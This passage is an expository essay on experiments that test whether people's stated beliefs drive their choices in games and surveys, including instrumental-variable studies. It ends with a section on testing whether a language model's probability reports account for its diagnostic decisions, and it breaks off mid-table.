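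Random mistakes could produce many of these failures, so Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker also tested whether the same belief lay behind people's actions and their stated beliefs. They treated actions as noisy responses to the payoffs of the game and stated beliefs as noisy responses to the payoffs of the scoring rule, then estimated the average belief behind each. Schotter and Trevino note that in most of the games, the test rejected the hypothesis that the two were the same.

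People's stated beliefs also showed systematically deeper strategic thinking than their actions. According to an earlier version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, people seemed to pay more attention to their opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing.

A player's choice can conflict with her stated belief even when she gives both carefully, because she may consider different things for each. Suppose that going up pays her 9 if her opponent goes left and 1 if he goes right, while going down pays her 4 either way. Her opponent earns more by going right, whatever she does. When she chooses, she looks only at her own payoffs and treats left and right as equally likely, so up is worth 5 on average and she picks it. When the experimenter asks what her opponent will do, she looks at his payoffs and says there is an 80 percent chance that he will go right. At that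 probability, up is worth only 2.6 on average, so she should have gone down.

The scoring rule is unlikely to have caused this pattern. Risk aversion pulls reports towards equal probabilities, which would make people look less, not more, attentive to their opponent's incentives when they report.

In *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, Rey-Biel had 80 students in London play ten two-player games with three actions each. The two players' payoffs always added up to £12. At the end, he drew one game at random and paid the students up to £11 for their action in it and up to £2 for the accuracy of their stated belief. Half the students stated a belief before each action, while the others chose all ten actions before hearing anything about beliefs.

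Schotter and Trevino report that Rey-Biel's subjects chose the best response to their stated beliefs 69.4 percent of the time in constant-sum games and 64.9 percent in games where the total payoff varied, or about 67 percent overall. Rey-Biel suggests several reasons why his results differ from those of Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker. When the total is fixed, a player cannot give up some of her own payoff to raise the pair's total. The payoffs in his tables were small whole numbers of pounds, so players had no exchange rate to apply. He also asked how many of the ten people in the other role would choose each action, which may be easier to think about than the probability that one person will.

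The fixed total can explain only part of the difference, since the rate of best responses was nearly as high when the total varied. It may also have made the reported beliefs seem to influence choices more than they did. In Rey-Biel's constant-sum games, the action that game theory recommends also has the highest guaranteed payoff, so a player can find it without predicting what her opponent will do. If she later reports that most opponents will play their recommended action too, the researcher will record her choice as a best response to that belief, even if she didn't use the belief to choose.

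### How far above chance the choices are

Best-response rates from different games are hard to compare because chance alone produces a higher rate when there are fewer actions. One way to adjust for this is to suppose that a share a of choices follow the stated belief exactly and the rest are random. With k actions, the best-response rate is then:

rate = a + (1 − a)/k

Wolff and Folli's *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* lists the rates from a number of experiments, including three not mentioned above. In Manski and Neri's experiment, one player hides $10 in one of two boxes and the other has to find it. Ivanov used games that people played only once, and Danz, Fehr and Kübler used games in which the total payoff varied. The last column below gives the value of a obtained from the formula.

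| Experiment | Actions | Best responses | Implied share following the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 78% |
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Ivanov, smaller games | 2 | 57% | 14% |
| Rey-Biel, constant total | 3 | 69.4% | 54% |
| Ivanov, larger games | 3 | 68% | 52% |
| Rey-Biel, varying total | 3 | 64.9% | 47% |
| Danz, Fehr and Kübler | 3 | 63% | 45% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker | 3 | 52% | 28% |

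These shares are rough because real mistakes are not uniformly random. Every rate is above chance, which is hard to reconcile with the view that stated beliefs have nothing to do with choices. But most rates are far below what they would be if people acted on the number they gave and made only occasional mistakes.

Schotter and Trevino conclude from their literature survey that people generally do use the beliefs they state. Some of their evidence comes from outside games. Armantier and colleagues asked members of an American survey panel what inflation they expected over the next year, and later offered them ten choices between a fixed payment and one that depended on inflation. People's stated expectations were highly correlated with the point at which they switched from one payment to the other. This problem is simpler than a game, because inflation does not depend on what anybody expects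 the respondent to do.

### When asking changes the play

All of these tests compare a person's choice with her reported beliefs, and she knows, or soon finds out, that an experimenter is interested in those beliefs. Being asked might lead her to start making predictions and acting on them. If it does, beliefs and choices will agree more closely in experiments than when nobody asks.

Rutström and Wilcox designed an experiment to detect this. Students at the University of South Carolina played the following game for 36 rounds with a fixed partner. Each unit was worth 20 cents, so the largest payoff was $3.80.

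| | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses up | 19, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row player chooses down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In one group of 40 pairs, nobody was asked about beliefs. In a second group of 46 pairs, players guessed their partner's next move each round for no reward. In the third group, also of 46 pairs, players stated a probability in tenths and earned up to 10 cents for it under a quadratic rule.

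The scored question changed how row players chose in the first 12 rounds, though the effect was only marginally significant. No difference was detectable in the last 12 rounds. Asking for an unrewarded guess had no significant effect on row players, and neither question affected column players, whose possible payoffs were all 0 or 1.

Rutström and Wilcox inferred the beliefs that best explained the row players' choices. Row players who were not asked for a probability began as though they expected left with a probability of 89 percent, when column players chose it 40 percent of the time in the first round. Those who were asked the scored question began as though they expected 45 percent, and the actual rate was 35 percent. The players who were not asked needed perhaps twenty rounds to catch up. Rutström and Wilcox conjecture that the prize of 19 attracts people to up automatically, and that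 stating a probability makes them stop and consider why the column player would let them win it.

That explanation is plausible, but the figure of 89 percent has a standard error of 29 points. The belief is also inferred, and a strong attraction to the large prize would look the same in the model as a strong expectation of left.

Other experiments differ on whether asking people for their beliefs changes their choices. Schotter and Trevino describe three in which people decided how much to contribute to a shared fund. In Croson's experiment, people who stated beliefs contributed less than others at first, but the difference had disappeared by the end. Gächter and Renner found that stating beliefs raised contributions and that the effect grew over ten rounds. Wilcox and Feltovich found no effect. Nyarko and Schotter also ran their game without asking for beliefs and found no significant change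 in how often people chose each colour.

Schotter and Trevino suggest that asking people for their beliefs mostly speeds up learning, so that they sooner reach the behaviour they would have settled into anyway. This fits the results of Croson and of Rutström and Wilcox, but it would not explain a difference that grows with experience. Even if asking doesn't change how often people choose each action overall, it may make each person's choices more consistent with the beliefs they report. In Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker's study, people chose the best response to their stated beliefs 59 percent of the time when they stated them before choosing, and 52 percent of the time otherwise.

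### When inferred beliefs predict better

Rutström and Wilcox also compared how well stated and inferred beliefs predicted row players' choices, and their results contradict Nyarko and Schotter's. They couldn't learn much from best-response rates. Up is the best response for any row player who puts the chance of left above 5 percent, yet row players chose up in only about 60 to 70 percent of rounds. Row players had a good reason not to choose up every time, because doing so teaches their partners to avoid left.

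The researchers instead calculated the correlation between each row player's belief and her choice of up. It averaged 0.21 for stated beliefs and 0.27 for beliefs inferred from a weighted average of the partner's past moves. It averaged 0.29 for a more flexible version, in which the inferred belief could also depend on both players' moves in the previous round. Only the difference between the stated beliefs and the flexible version was statistically convincing. Stated beliefs predicted the rounds in which a player would switch about as well as the flexible version did, and somewhat better than the simple one.

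I would not read too much into the flexible version's advantage. That version includes the row player's own last move, so it can fit habits in her play that have nothing to do with what she expects. Rutström and Wilcox themselves say that the term for that move may reflect strategy as much as prediction.

*(Correction to the paragraph above, which should begin: "The flexible version's advantage is weak evidence that inferred beliefs are closer to the real ones.")*

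The results for column players, who had no large prize to tempt them, closely resembled Nyarko and Schotter's. Stated beliefs may predict choices better when no action has an especially tempting payoff, but two games are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Errors, preferences and misunderstandings

A person can fail to best respond to her stated belief for reasons unrelated to the belief, such as a mistake. Mistakes are more likely when they cost little. In the Green and Red game, a player who gives Green a 45 percent chance loses only a quarter of a point, or about one cent, by choosing Red. If costs explain the failures, people should best respond more often when their stated belief strongly favours one action. Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksman found this pattern. People in their experiment best responded about 62 percent of the time overall, but 70 to 85 percent when they gave one of the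 opponent's actions more than an 85 percent chance. Schotter and Trevino note that Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker found the opposite.

The calculation also assumes that people want as much money as possible from the current round. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer a safe action with a lower average payoff, and someone who cares about fairness may give up money to help an opponent. Others may accept a lower payoff now to influence later rounds. In a 20-round experiment by Hyndman, Ozbay, Schotter and Ehrblatt, some players repeatedly chose an action that was not a best response to their own stated beliefs, apparently to teach their opponents to expect it. Only pairs that included such a player converged on the equilibrium, the pair of actions where neither player can gain by changing only their own action.

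Wolff and Folli's experiments remove most of these motives. Participants at the University of Konstanz had to pick one of four labelled boxes. They won €7 if their box differed from the one chosen by a randomly selected person in an experiment about a year earlier, and nothing otherwise. With only one possible prize, even a participant who dislikes risk should choose the box most likely to win. And since the other person had already chosen, participants had nobody to be fair to or teach. Their best response was therefore the box they thought the other person was least likely to have chosen.

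In the main experiment, 55 people did this 24 times and stated a probability for each box after each choice. When a single box had the lowest stated probability, they had chosen it 68.4 percent of the time. By the formula above, this means that about 58 percent of choices followed the stated beliefs. Risk aversion and social preferences may well matter in other games, but large inconsistencies remain even when neither is a factor.

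Misunderstanding is harder to dismiss, even in a task this simple. In a later experiment, Wolff and Folli excluded 30 of 110 participants because, in at least half of the rounds, they had chosen the box they thought the other person was most likely to pick, which is the worst possible response to that belief. The payment scheme gave them no reason to hedge, so some may have thought that the aim was to match. Rey-Biel required his participants to pass a test on how to read the payoff tables, and all of them did. If a best-response rate includes people who misread the task, it partly reflects how clear the instructions were.

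### Beliefs that shift between one question and the next

Wolff and Folli propose another explanation. Someone who has no settled view may think an event likely at one moment and unlikely a few minutes later, without having learned anything. In their model, a person has a range of possible probabilities in mind, some more plausible to her than others. Whenever she needs a belief, she draws one of them at random and treats it as correct. She draws once when she chooses and again when she reports her belief.

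In the Green and Red game, suppose one player's estimate of the chance of Green is equally likely to fall anywhere between 20 and 80 percent. Another player's estimate only ever falls between 45 and 55 percent. Both would say 50 percent on average, and Green is the best response to that. The second player always chooses Green and always reports a belief that calls for it. The first player's draw falls below 40 percent a third of the time, in which case it calls for Red. If e is the probability of drawing a belief that calls for the wrong action, her choice will agree with her report with probability:

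e² + (1 − e)²

The first term covers the cases in which both draws are wrong, and the second covers those in which both are right. When e is 1/3, her choices agree with her reports only 56 percent of the time. Even with an error rate of 20 percent, they agree only 68 percent of the time. The person in this model acts on a real belief every time, and her report comes from the same source as her choice.

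The model came after the main experiment. Wolff and Folli had shown participants between 0 and 360 of the earlier choices before each decision, expecting that more information would make beliefs firmer and best responses more common. The added information had no effect overall. They then reasoned that a large sample should make a belief firmer if it agrees with the belief and less firm if it contradicts it. So they split the cases by whether the box the participant had stated was least likely was also the least popular in the sample. As the sample grew from very small to 360, the fitted rate of best responses rose from about 74 to 81 percent where the two boxes matched and fell from about 62 to 47 percent where they did not.

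This fits the model, but the sorting relies on the stated beliefs. Someone who sees hundreds of choices and then names the wrong box as least popular may just have been careless with her report, and a careless report will often disagree with her action too. In a later experiment, Wolff and Folli asked for a belief before showing the sample and sorted the cases by that report instead, and the pattern disappeared. They found afterwards, by simulation, that their model predicts almost no effect when the cases are sorted this way, so the result neither supports the model nor counts against it.

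In a more direct test, Wolff and Folli asked 58 new participants to state their probabilities, waited seven seconds, and asked again without giving any new information. In at least two of the six rounds, 43 of the 58 changed which box they thought least likely. Over all rounds, the two reports agreed on the least likely box only 57 percent of the time. The second request mentioned an interest in whether estimates change over time, which may have encouraged some people to change theirs. But people whose action had matched their first report were about 20 percentage points more likely to give a consistent second report, which a wish to please the experimenter would not obviously explain.

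Wolff and Folli also asked people how certain they were of the probabilities they had just stated, on a scale from 0 to 100. Economists call a person's doubt about her own answer cognitive uncertainty. When someone's certainty was one standard deviation above her usual level, she was about 4 percentage points more likely to have best responded. The effect is statistically clear but small, so either people are poor judges of their own uncertainty or much of the inconsistency has other causes.

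### Telling noise from a different belief

A best-response rate cannot show whether people act on a noisy version of the belief they report or on a different belief altogether. Suppose that in a group of players choosing between Green and Red, everyone's estimates wander between 20 and 80 percent, and their choices agree with their reports 56 percent of the time. A second group can have the same best-response rate even though everyone in it steadily reports 60 percent, if 56 percent of them act on that belief and choose Green while the other 44 percent act on a belief of 30 percent and choose Red.

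Asking people for their beliefs twice would distinguish the two groups. If a person's report and choice are separate draws from the same range, her two reports should call for the same action as often as her report and choice agree. In the first group, both rates are 56 percent. In the second, the two reports always agree, but 44 percent of people act against them. Reports that are consistent with each other but not with a person's choices would therefore reveal that she acts on a different belief from the one she states.

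Wolff and Folli's results look more like the first group. Their participants' reports agreed with each other 57 percent of the time, while reports and choices agreed 68.4 percent of the time in the main experiment. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different people with different amounts of information, but it doesn't suggest that people report a stable belief and then ignore it when they choose.

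Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker's results look more like the second group. If reports and actions were only noisy versions of one belief, the noise should largely cancel in the averages, but the average belief behind the actions differed from the one behind the reports. The games may explain the contrast. People in the 14 games had to think about an opponent's payoffs, unlike people picking a box in Konstanz, and they seem to have thought about those payoffs more when asked for a prediction.

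But Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker had to infer from people's choices the beliefs behind them, which brings back the identification problem. A player who cares about her opponent's payoff, or dislikes risk, could act on the belief she reports and still appear to have a different one. An experimenter could largely avoid this by using the same 14 games but having each point add to the chance of winning a single prize, and by matching people with the recorded moves of earlier players. Each participant could also choose and report twice, with other tasks in between so that she could not remember her answers. If her reports and choices were equally steady but contradicted each other, the contradiction would be hard to explain as noise, risk aversion or kindness.

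## Whether changing a belief changes the choice

People's choices match their stated beliefs more often than chance would predict, but this does not show that the beliefs cause the choices, because something else could produce the same match. In *Health versus income amid COVID-19*, participants divided tokens between a cause that protected health and one that protected incomes. They also predicted the median contribution to each cause, earning a dollar for each correct answer. Their predictions were strongly correlated with their own contributions. They may have followed what they thought the majority would do, but they made their predictions after choosing, so they may also have assumed that the majority was like them.

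### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much people's purchases of insurance depend on the chance of a loss they state. If the effect is linear, comparing people with higher and lower beliefs gives:

estimated effect = true effect + covariance(belief, other influences on the choice) / variance(belief)

The covariance is positive if the belief and the other influences tend to rise together. For example, anxious people may expect more losses and also like the feeling of being insured. If each percentage point of belief really raises the chance of buying by 0.4 points, a covariance of 0.016 and a variance of 0.04 would add 0.016 / 0.04 = 0.4 to the estimate, so the researcher would estimate 0.8 points.

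A trait that affects both the belief and the choice can also hide the belief's effect on the choice. Careful people may expect few burglaries because they lock their doors, but also buy insurance because they are careful. The covariance is then negative and the estimate is too low.

Traits of this kind affect how people answer questions about trust. According to *On the economics and biology of trust*, attitudes to risk and dislike of betrayal predict survey measures of trust as much as they predict trusting behaviour in experiments. Someone who says strangers can't be trusted may partly mean that she would hate to be cheated, and that dislike would also make her reluctant to hand over money.

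The choice can also influence the stated belief. Someone who has just bought insurance may overstate the chance of a loss to justify the purchase, which would make the estimated effect of belief on choice too large.

The false-consensus effect, the tendency to expect others to act as one does, will also exaggerate the effect of beliefs in any game where people give more when they expect others to. Generous people will expect others to be generous, and selfish people will expect others to be selfish, even if their expectations don't affect what they give. In a game where people earn more by giving less when others give more, the same tendency would hide the effect of beliefs or even reverse its sign.

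Random error in the reports makes the estimated effect too small, which is called attenuation. A trait that affects both the reported belief and the choice can make the estimate too large, so the two biases can cancel out. If attenuation reduces a true effect of 0.5 to 0.4 and the trait adds 0.1, the estimate will be correct by accident.

### Dividing one effect by another

The remedy is to find something that changes people's beliefs for reasons unrelated to their tastes, and that affects their choices only by changing those beliefs. Economists call this an instrumental variable, or instrument. The simplest estimate is a ratio:

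effect of belief on choice = effect of instrument on choice / effect of instrument on belief

Suppose an insurer sends a leaflet about local losses to half of its customers, chosen at random. Those who receive it put their chance of a loss at 25 percent on average, and 52 percent of them buy the policy. The others put the chance at 20 percent, and 50 percent of them buy. The leaflet raised beliefs by 5 percentage points and purchases by 2, so each 1-point increase in belief raised purchases by 0.4 points. Because the insurer chose the customers at random, both groups have about the same share of anxious people. Random errors in the reports also average out within each group, so they don't attenuate the ratio.

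The calculation depends on the exclusion assumption, that the instrument affects the choice only through the belief. This assumption would fail if the leaflet also reminded customers that the policy existed. If the reminder accounted for 1 of the 2 extra points of purchases, the true effect of the belief was 1/5, or 0.2. The error is larger when the instrument has less effect on beliefs. If the leaflet had raised the stated chance by only 1 point, the same reminder would have added 1 to the estimated effect, instead of 0.2.

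Randomisation makes the two groups similar before the leaflet arrives, but it does not guarantee exclusion, because the leaflet could still affect choices in ways other than by changing the belief. Researchers therefore have to defend the exclusion assumption by argument, or design the experiment so that such effects are unlikely.

### A random change to the return on trust

In *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014) built an instrument into a laboratory experiment. A trust game has two players, a trustor and a trustee. The trustor decides how much money to send to the trustee, the experimenter usually multiplies this amount, and the trustee then decides how much to send back. Trustors who expect a large return have more reason to send money, but people who are generous anyway may also expect generosity from others.

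The researchers used a random draw to change the amount sent back and told only the trustor how it had changed. A trustor with a favourable draw could expect more money back than one with an unfavourable draw, however trusting either of them was. Because the trustee could not react to the draw, the trustor had no reason to expect him to behave differently. Trustors also stated how much they expected back, so the researchers could compare the draw's effect on those expectations with its effect on how much trustors sent.

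The instrumental estimate was statistically significant. De Oliveira, Spraggon and Denny (2016), in *Instrumenting Beliefs in Threshold Public Goods*, report that the effect in this study was between 0.54 and 0.56, so trustors sent a little over half a unit more for each extra unit of stated belief. The estimate did not differ significantly from the ordinary one, which compares trustors who hold different beliefs.

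In the 2010 version of the study, Costa-Gomes and colleagues called the two estimates comparable. In the 2012 version, they added that the instrumental estimate was slightly but not significantly smaller, which they thought consistent with a mild effect of social norms or other omitted influences. Both the 2012 version and the article published in 2014 conclude that the result confirms the causal role of beliefs.

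The similarity of the two estimates could mean that the ordinary comparison has little bias, or that its biases offset each other. If random error were the only problem, the instrumental estimate should have been larger. Instrumental estimates are less precise, because they use only the differences in belief that the instrument caused, so a moderate bias could easily go undetected.

The random draw changed how much money trustors could expect without changing how kind they should expect the trustee to be. In an ordinary comparison, these expectations go together, since a trustor who expects a large return usually thinks well of the trustee. A trustor who fears betrayal may care about the trustee's kindness as well as the money. Because the estimates were so close, expected kindness probably added little to the effect of expected money in this game.

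Paying trustors for accurate predictions can create a problem if they predict only the response to the amount they send. A trustor who sends nothing knows that the trustee has nothing to return, so she can be sure of winning a prize for accuracy. The prize would then reduce the amounts sent, which the experiment uses to measure trust. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), which analyses when belief questions distort the action, notes that some experimenters avoid the problem by asking about the response to every possible action, as Bellemare and colleagues did in the ultimatum game. The prediction task is then the same whatever the person chooses.

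### Contributions to a shared fund

De Oliveira and colleagues used information about other people's behaviour as their instrument. In their game, each of four players has 10 cents and decides how much to put into a group account. If the account reaches 20 cents, every player receives another 20 cents. Otherwise, the contributions are lost.

The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and collected 1,447 usable responses. Participants guessed the average contribution of the other three members of their group, earning a 20-cent bonus if they were correct, and then chose their own contribution. Before guessing, some saw what ten earlier participants had contributed. The researchers told them, truthfully, that these ten people would not be in their group and could not affect their earnings.

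Most of these lists were random samples, but for some participants the researchers selected contributions that averaged either 2 or 8 cents, with either a small or a larger spread. They used both the average and the spread as instruments, which let them check the exclusion assumption. If both affect participants' own contributions only through beliefs, they should give the same estimate, apart from chance. The instruments passed this check, but both come from the same list, so the check could miss a flaw they share.

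One possible flaw is that the list suggested what a decent person gives. Someone who contributes 8 cents because it seems customary is responding to the list, but not through her prediction about her own group. De Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that such information can change what people see as the social norm as well as what they expect others to do.

They found no evidence that beliefs were endogenous, meaning correlated with unmeasured influences on the choice. In one part of the experiment, 438 participants chose a contribution without the list, then saw it, stated a belief and chose again. A belief that was 1 cent higher raised the second contribution by about 0.45 cents, and the first contribution mattered about as much.

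A participant who wanted only to earn money would have responded differently. Suppose she is certain of what the other three will give:

| Average she expects from the others, cents | Total from the others | Her most profitable contribution | Her earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 22 |
| 6 | 18 | 2 | 28 |
| 8 | 24 | 0 | 30 |

Her contribution rises with her belief and then falls, because she gives only enough to fill the gap. A steady increase of 0.45 cents better fits conditional cooperators, people who give more when they expect others to give more. If the participants were conditional cooperators, their beliefs influenced their choices, but a researcher who put those beliefs into a model of purely selfish players would have predicted the wrong contributions.

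Alexander Smith studied a linear public goods game, in which a selfish player does best by giving nothing, whatever she believes about the others. Using contributions from earlier rounds as instruments, he estimated effects of beliefs on contributions between 0.45 and 0.57. Unlike de Oliveira and colleagues, he found significant evidence that beliefs were endogenous. His participants stated their beliefs on the same screen as they chose their contributions, and de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that this may have encouraged participants to make the two consistent.

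The studies differ in too many other ways to settle that. The exclusion assumption is also harder to defend for Smith's instrument than for a random draw, because people can respond to an earlier round directly, out of habit or resentment, without changing their predictions.

De Oliveira and colleagues point out that the effect is about one half in all three studies, and suggest that the relationship may be fairly robust across very different games. The agreement is encouraging, but it would be strange if people were calculating how to earn the most money, because the games reward different responses to the same belief. In the two public goods games, at least, people seem more likely to have partly matched what they expected others to contribute.

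An instrument that has several effects can inflate the estimated effect of beliefs on choices. In *The role of personality beliefs and “small talk” in strategic behaviour*, the small-talk group in a public goods game expected their partners to contribute 13 experimental pounds on average, compared with 10.3 in the control group, and contributed 12.6 pounds themselves, compared with 9.8. Using small talk as an instrument would give an effect of 2.8/2.7, or about 1.04, roughly twice as large as in the other studies.

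But talking to someone can also make you like them, and people may give more to a partner they like, regardless of what they expect in return. If the true effect of beliefs were one half, the higher expectations would explain only about 1.35 of the extra 2.8 pounds, and the rest would have come from liking or something else.

### Giving people a fact

Outside the laboratory, researchers can try to change a belief by giving people information, since they usually cannot change the event the belief is about. For example, they can tell some students, chosen at random, what graduates earn and compare them with students who were not told. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews the many studies of this kind, on subjects including school choice, vaccination, taxes and household spending.

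They recommend asking for beliefs before giving the information, because people may be wrong in opposite directions. In one of their examples, Cruces and colleagues told people their place in the income distribution, which some had overestimated and others underestimated. Suppose a message raises beliefs by 10 points in one half of a sample and lowers them by 10 in the other half, and that each point of belief changes a choice by 0.4. The choice then rises by 4 points in one half and falls by 4 in the other, so the average effect is zero even though everyone responded. Only someone who knew the original beliefs could separate the two halves.

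Estimating how much a change in belief changes a choice requires measuring beliefs after people receive information, as well as measuring what they do. Haaland and colleagues note that most studies in developing countries measure only behaviour. For example, Kremer and Miguel found that information on avoiding worm infections had little effect, while Madajewicz and colleagues found that information about arsenic led many households to change wells. Without data on beliefs, it is hard to tell whether people disbelieved the advice about worms or believed it but had other reasons not to follow it.

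The contraception study in Mozambique measured both beliefs and intentions. Among women who had underestimated the risk of pregnancy, stated risk rose by 23.5 points and intentions rose by 4.4 points. If the message worked only by changing the stated risk, each one-point rise in stated risk raised intentions by about 0.19 points.

The women who had overestimated the risk give some reason to doubt that, because their intentions did not fall when their stated risk did. Any conversation about pregnancy may make women think about contraception, which could have offset the effect of the lower risk. If so, the conversation itself also contributed to the 4.4 points, and 0.19 is too high.

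Economists call it priming when information makes a subject more prominent in people's minds without necessarily changing what they believe about it. Priming should affect people whether or not they already knew the fact, while a change in belief should matter most for those who were furthest from the truth. Haaland and colleagues say that researchers often treat larger effects among people with larger initial errors as evidence of genuine belief change.

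Participants may also give the answers they think the researcher wants, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. If they report a larger change in belief than they experienced, but choose as they otherwise would, the ratio of the change in choice to the change in belief will be too small. If the study measures a stated intention instead of an actual choice, they may exaggerate both changes, and the ratio could be too large or too small.

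People may also repeat their original answer to seem consistent. Suppose a message changes someone's belief by 10 points and her chance of buying insurance by 4 points, but she reports a change in belief of only 5. The researcher will calculate that each point of belief changes her chance of buying by 0.8 points instead of 0.4. Haaland and colleagues cite two studies, by Roth and Wohlfart and by Clifford and colleagues, in which asking for beliefs beforehand made little difference to the results. Where asking beforehand might matter, they suggest phrasing the second question differently or asking about a related outcome.

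Records of what people did are harder to distort than stated intentions, and using them reduces the risk that participants are only trying to please the researcher. Laudenbach and colleagues used data from investors' accounts to study how beliefs about stock returns affect investment, and Bottan and Perez-Truglia studied how expected house prices affect when people sell their homes. Even with such records, a message about house prices could make an owner think about selling for the first time, so the exclusion assumption is still necessary.

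### From average effects to individual beliefs

The trust game provides the best evidence for the causal reading, because the random draw was unrelated to trustors' tastes and gave them little reason to change their behaviour other than a different expected return. The result is hard to reconcile with the sceptical view that reports and choices come from separate processes, since we would then have no reason to expect a change that raised people's stated beliefs to also raise the amounts they sent.

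The evidence does not show that people use the exact number they state when they decide. The insurance customers in the earlier example act on one probability and double it when they answer. A leaflet that raises the probability they act on by 5 points will raise the one they state by 10. If purchases rise by 4 points, the researcher will estimate an effect of 0.4 points per point of stated probability, but the effect per point of the probability they act on is 0.8. Random assignment cannot reveal the doubling, because it is the same in both groups.

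It also doesn't follow that changing the report alone would change the choice. An insurer could persuade a customer to write 30 percent on a form instead of 20 by telling her that most people round up, but this would give her no new reason to buy. The experiments give people a reason to expect something different, which changes both the report and the choice. An estimate of 0.4 therefore predicts the effect of giving people another such reason, for example in a second leaflet with better evidence.

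The same average effect can also arise from very different individual responses. An average effect of one half could mean that everyone responds by half a point to each point of belief, or that half of people respond by a full point and the rest not at all. The estimate gives more weight to people whose beliefs changed most. Suppose a leaflet moves the beliefs of new customers by 10 points but does not move those of long-standing customers, who already know the risk. If new customers respond by 0.6 points per point of belief, the estimate for both groups together will be 0.6, even if long-standing customers would respond by only 0.1 to a message that did change their beliefs.

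To estimate the effect for one person, a researcher would have to change that person's belief many times and record the stated belief and the choice each time. This is difficult with people because they remember what they learned and said in earlier trials, so no two trials would start from the same point.

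## Whether an AI system's reports account for its decisions

A language model normally carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so a researcher can give it the same case a hundred times from the same starting point. The researcher can also ask for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. Because neither conversation contains the other's text, the question about probability cannot affect the decision. With people, asking about beliefs can change the choice that follows, as Rutström and Wilcox found with their row players.

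Preferences are harder to establish. Nyarko and Schotter could work out which colour was the best response because they paid players by the point and could assume that players wanted more money. An AI model earns nothing for its diagnoses, and the researcher doesn't know how much weight it gives a missed case of heart disease relative to a false alarm. Diagnosing the disease at a reported risk of 15 percent could therefore be a best response or a mistake, so the researcher cannot compute a best-response rate.

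Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for conditions that a truthful report must meet whatever the model's preferences are. Other researchers write the payoffs into the prompt and check whether the model's decisions follow from them.

### Allowing for unknown goals and random choices

The framework of Yamin and colleagues is built on the perturbed utility maximiser, an agent that leans towards actions with higher expected utility but does not always take the best one. It picks the probabilities of its actions to maximise:

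sum over all actions a of q(a) × EU(a) − C(q)

- q(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a.
- EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, given the agent's belief.
- C(q) is a cost that depends on how the agent spreads its choices over the actions. It has to be strictly convex, which means that a mixture of two choice patterns costs less than the average of their separate costs.

For the walker deciding about the umbrella, taking it was worth 5 and leaving it was worth 4, so without the cost she would always take it. Suppose the cost is C(q) = q × ln(q) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − q), where q is the probability that she takes the umbrella. This cost is lowest when she chooses each action half the time. Her expected value minus the cost is 5 if she always takes the umbrella, 5.19 if she takes it half the time, and 5.31, the highest possible, if she takes it 73 percent of the time. The logit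 model with μ equal to 1 predicted the same 73 percent.

Other cost functions describe different kinds of agent. One penalises departures from a default policy, much as developers often train a model to earn rewards while staying close to an earlier version of itself. Others describe agents that prepare for the worst case or for whom paying attention takes effort. Because the class includes so many kinds of agent, a report that none of them could truthfully give fails a fairly lenient test.

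The framework does require that utility depend only on the action and the state, which here is whether the patient is ill, and not on anything else in the patient's description. Without this restriction, a researcher could explain any behaviour by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the model did with each patient and 0 to everything else, and the explanation would need no beliefs about illness. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, argues that some standard of this sort is unavoidable, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can rationalise any behaviour.

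Under this restriction, a model's values can be mistaken for its beliefs. Suppose a model reports a 30 percent risk of illness for each of 50 older and 50 younger patients, then diagnoses the illness in all the older patients and none of the younger ones. Of these patients, 22 of the older and 8 of the younger are ill. The model may have information that older patients are at greater risk and have left it out of the report. Or it may believe the risk is 30 percent for everyone and treat a missed diagnosis as worse in an older patient. The reports, decisions and outcomes would be the same in either case, so Yamin and colleagues choose to count as belief whatever part of the decision-making predicts illness. This convention is sensible for judging whether a report is complete, but it could mislead a developer who wants to know what the model values, since doctors weigh the same disease differently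 in different patients.

### What decisions reveal beyond the report

The first condition, sufficiency, is that the report contains all the information about the outcome that the agent used in deciding. If it does, then among patients with the same report, knowing the decision should not help predict who is ill.

Suppose a model reports a 30 percent risk for each of 100 patients and decides as follows:

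| Decision | Patients | Actually ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Cleared | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The model's report of 30 percent for every patient is perfectly calibrated, because 30 of the 100 patients are ill. But if that had been its actual belief about each patient, and it had chosen at random which 40 to diagnose, about 12 of the 40 diagnosed patients and 18 of the 60 cleared ones would have been ill. Its decisions separate the ill from the healthy far better than that, so the model must have used information that is missing from its report.

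One way to measure the gap is by how much it helps an observer predict illness. Predicting a 30 percent chance of illness for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21. Predicting 60 percent for the diagnosed and 10 percent for the cleared reduces the error by 29 percent, to 0.15.

Any perturbed utility maximiser that reports its belief truthfully must pass this test. Its choice probabilities depend on the patient only through that belief, so once the belief is fixed, any remaining randomness in its choice is unrelated to the illness. Yamin and colleagues prove that the same holds for agents that dislike risk or give too much weight to small probabilities. Such preferences could explain why someone in the experiments with people failed to best respond, but they cannot explain a failure of sufficiency.

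An agent that ignores the patient can easily pass the test. If a model reports a random number and takes a random action, neither contains information about the illness, so the decision adds none beyond the report. A model that clears every patient also passes.

### Whether decisions shift with the report

The second condition, monotonicity, requires that as the stated probability of illness rises, any shift in the model's choices is towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. With only two actions, the model must not diagnose illness less often as the reported risk rises. A model that reports and acts at random still passes, because it diagnoses equally often at every report. Showing that decisions and reports move together therefore requires a clear rise in how often the model diagnoses illness as the reported risk increases.

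A third action complicates matters. Suppose the model may also defer, and that its choices depend on the reported risk like this:

| Reported risk | Diagnose | Defer | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 15% | 80% |
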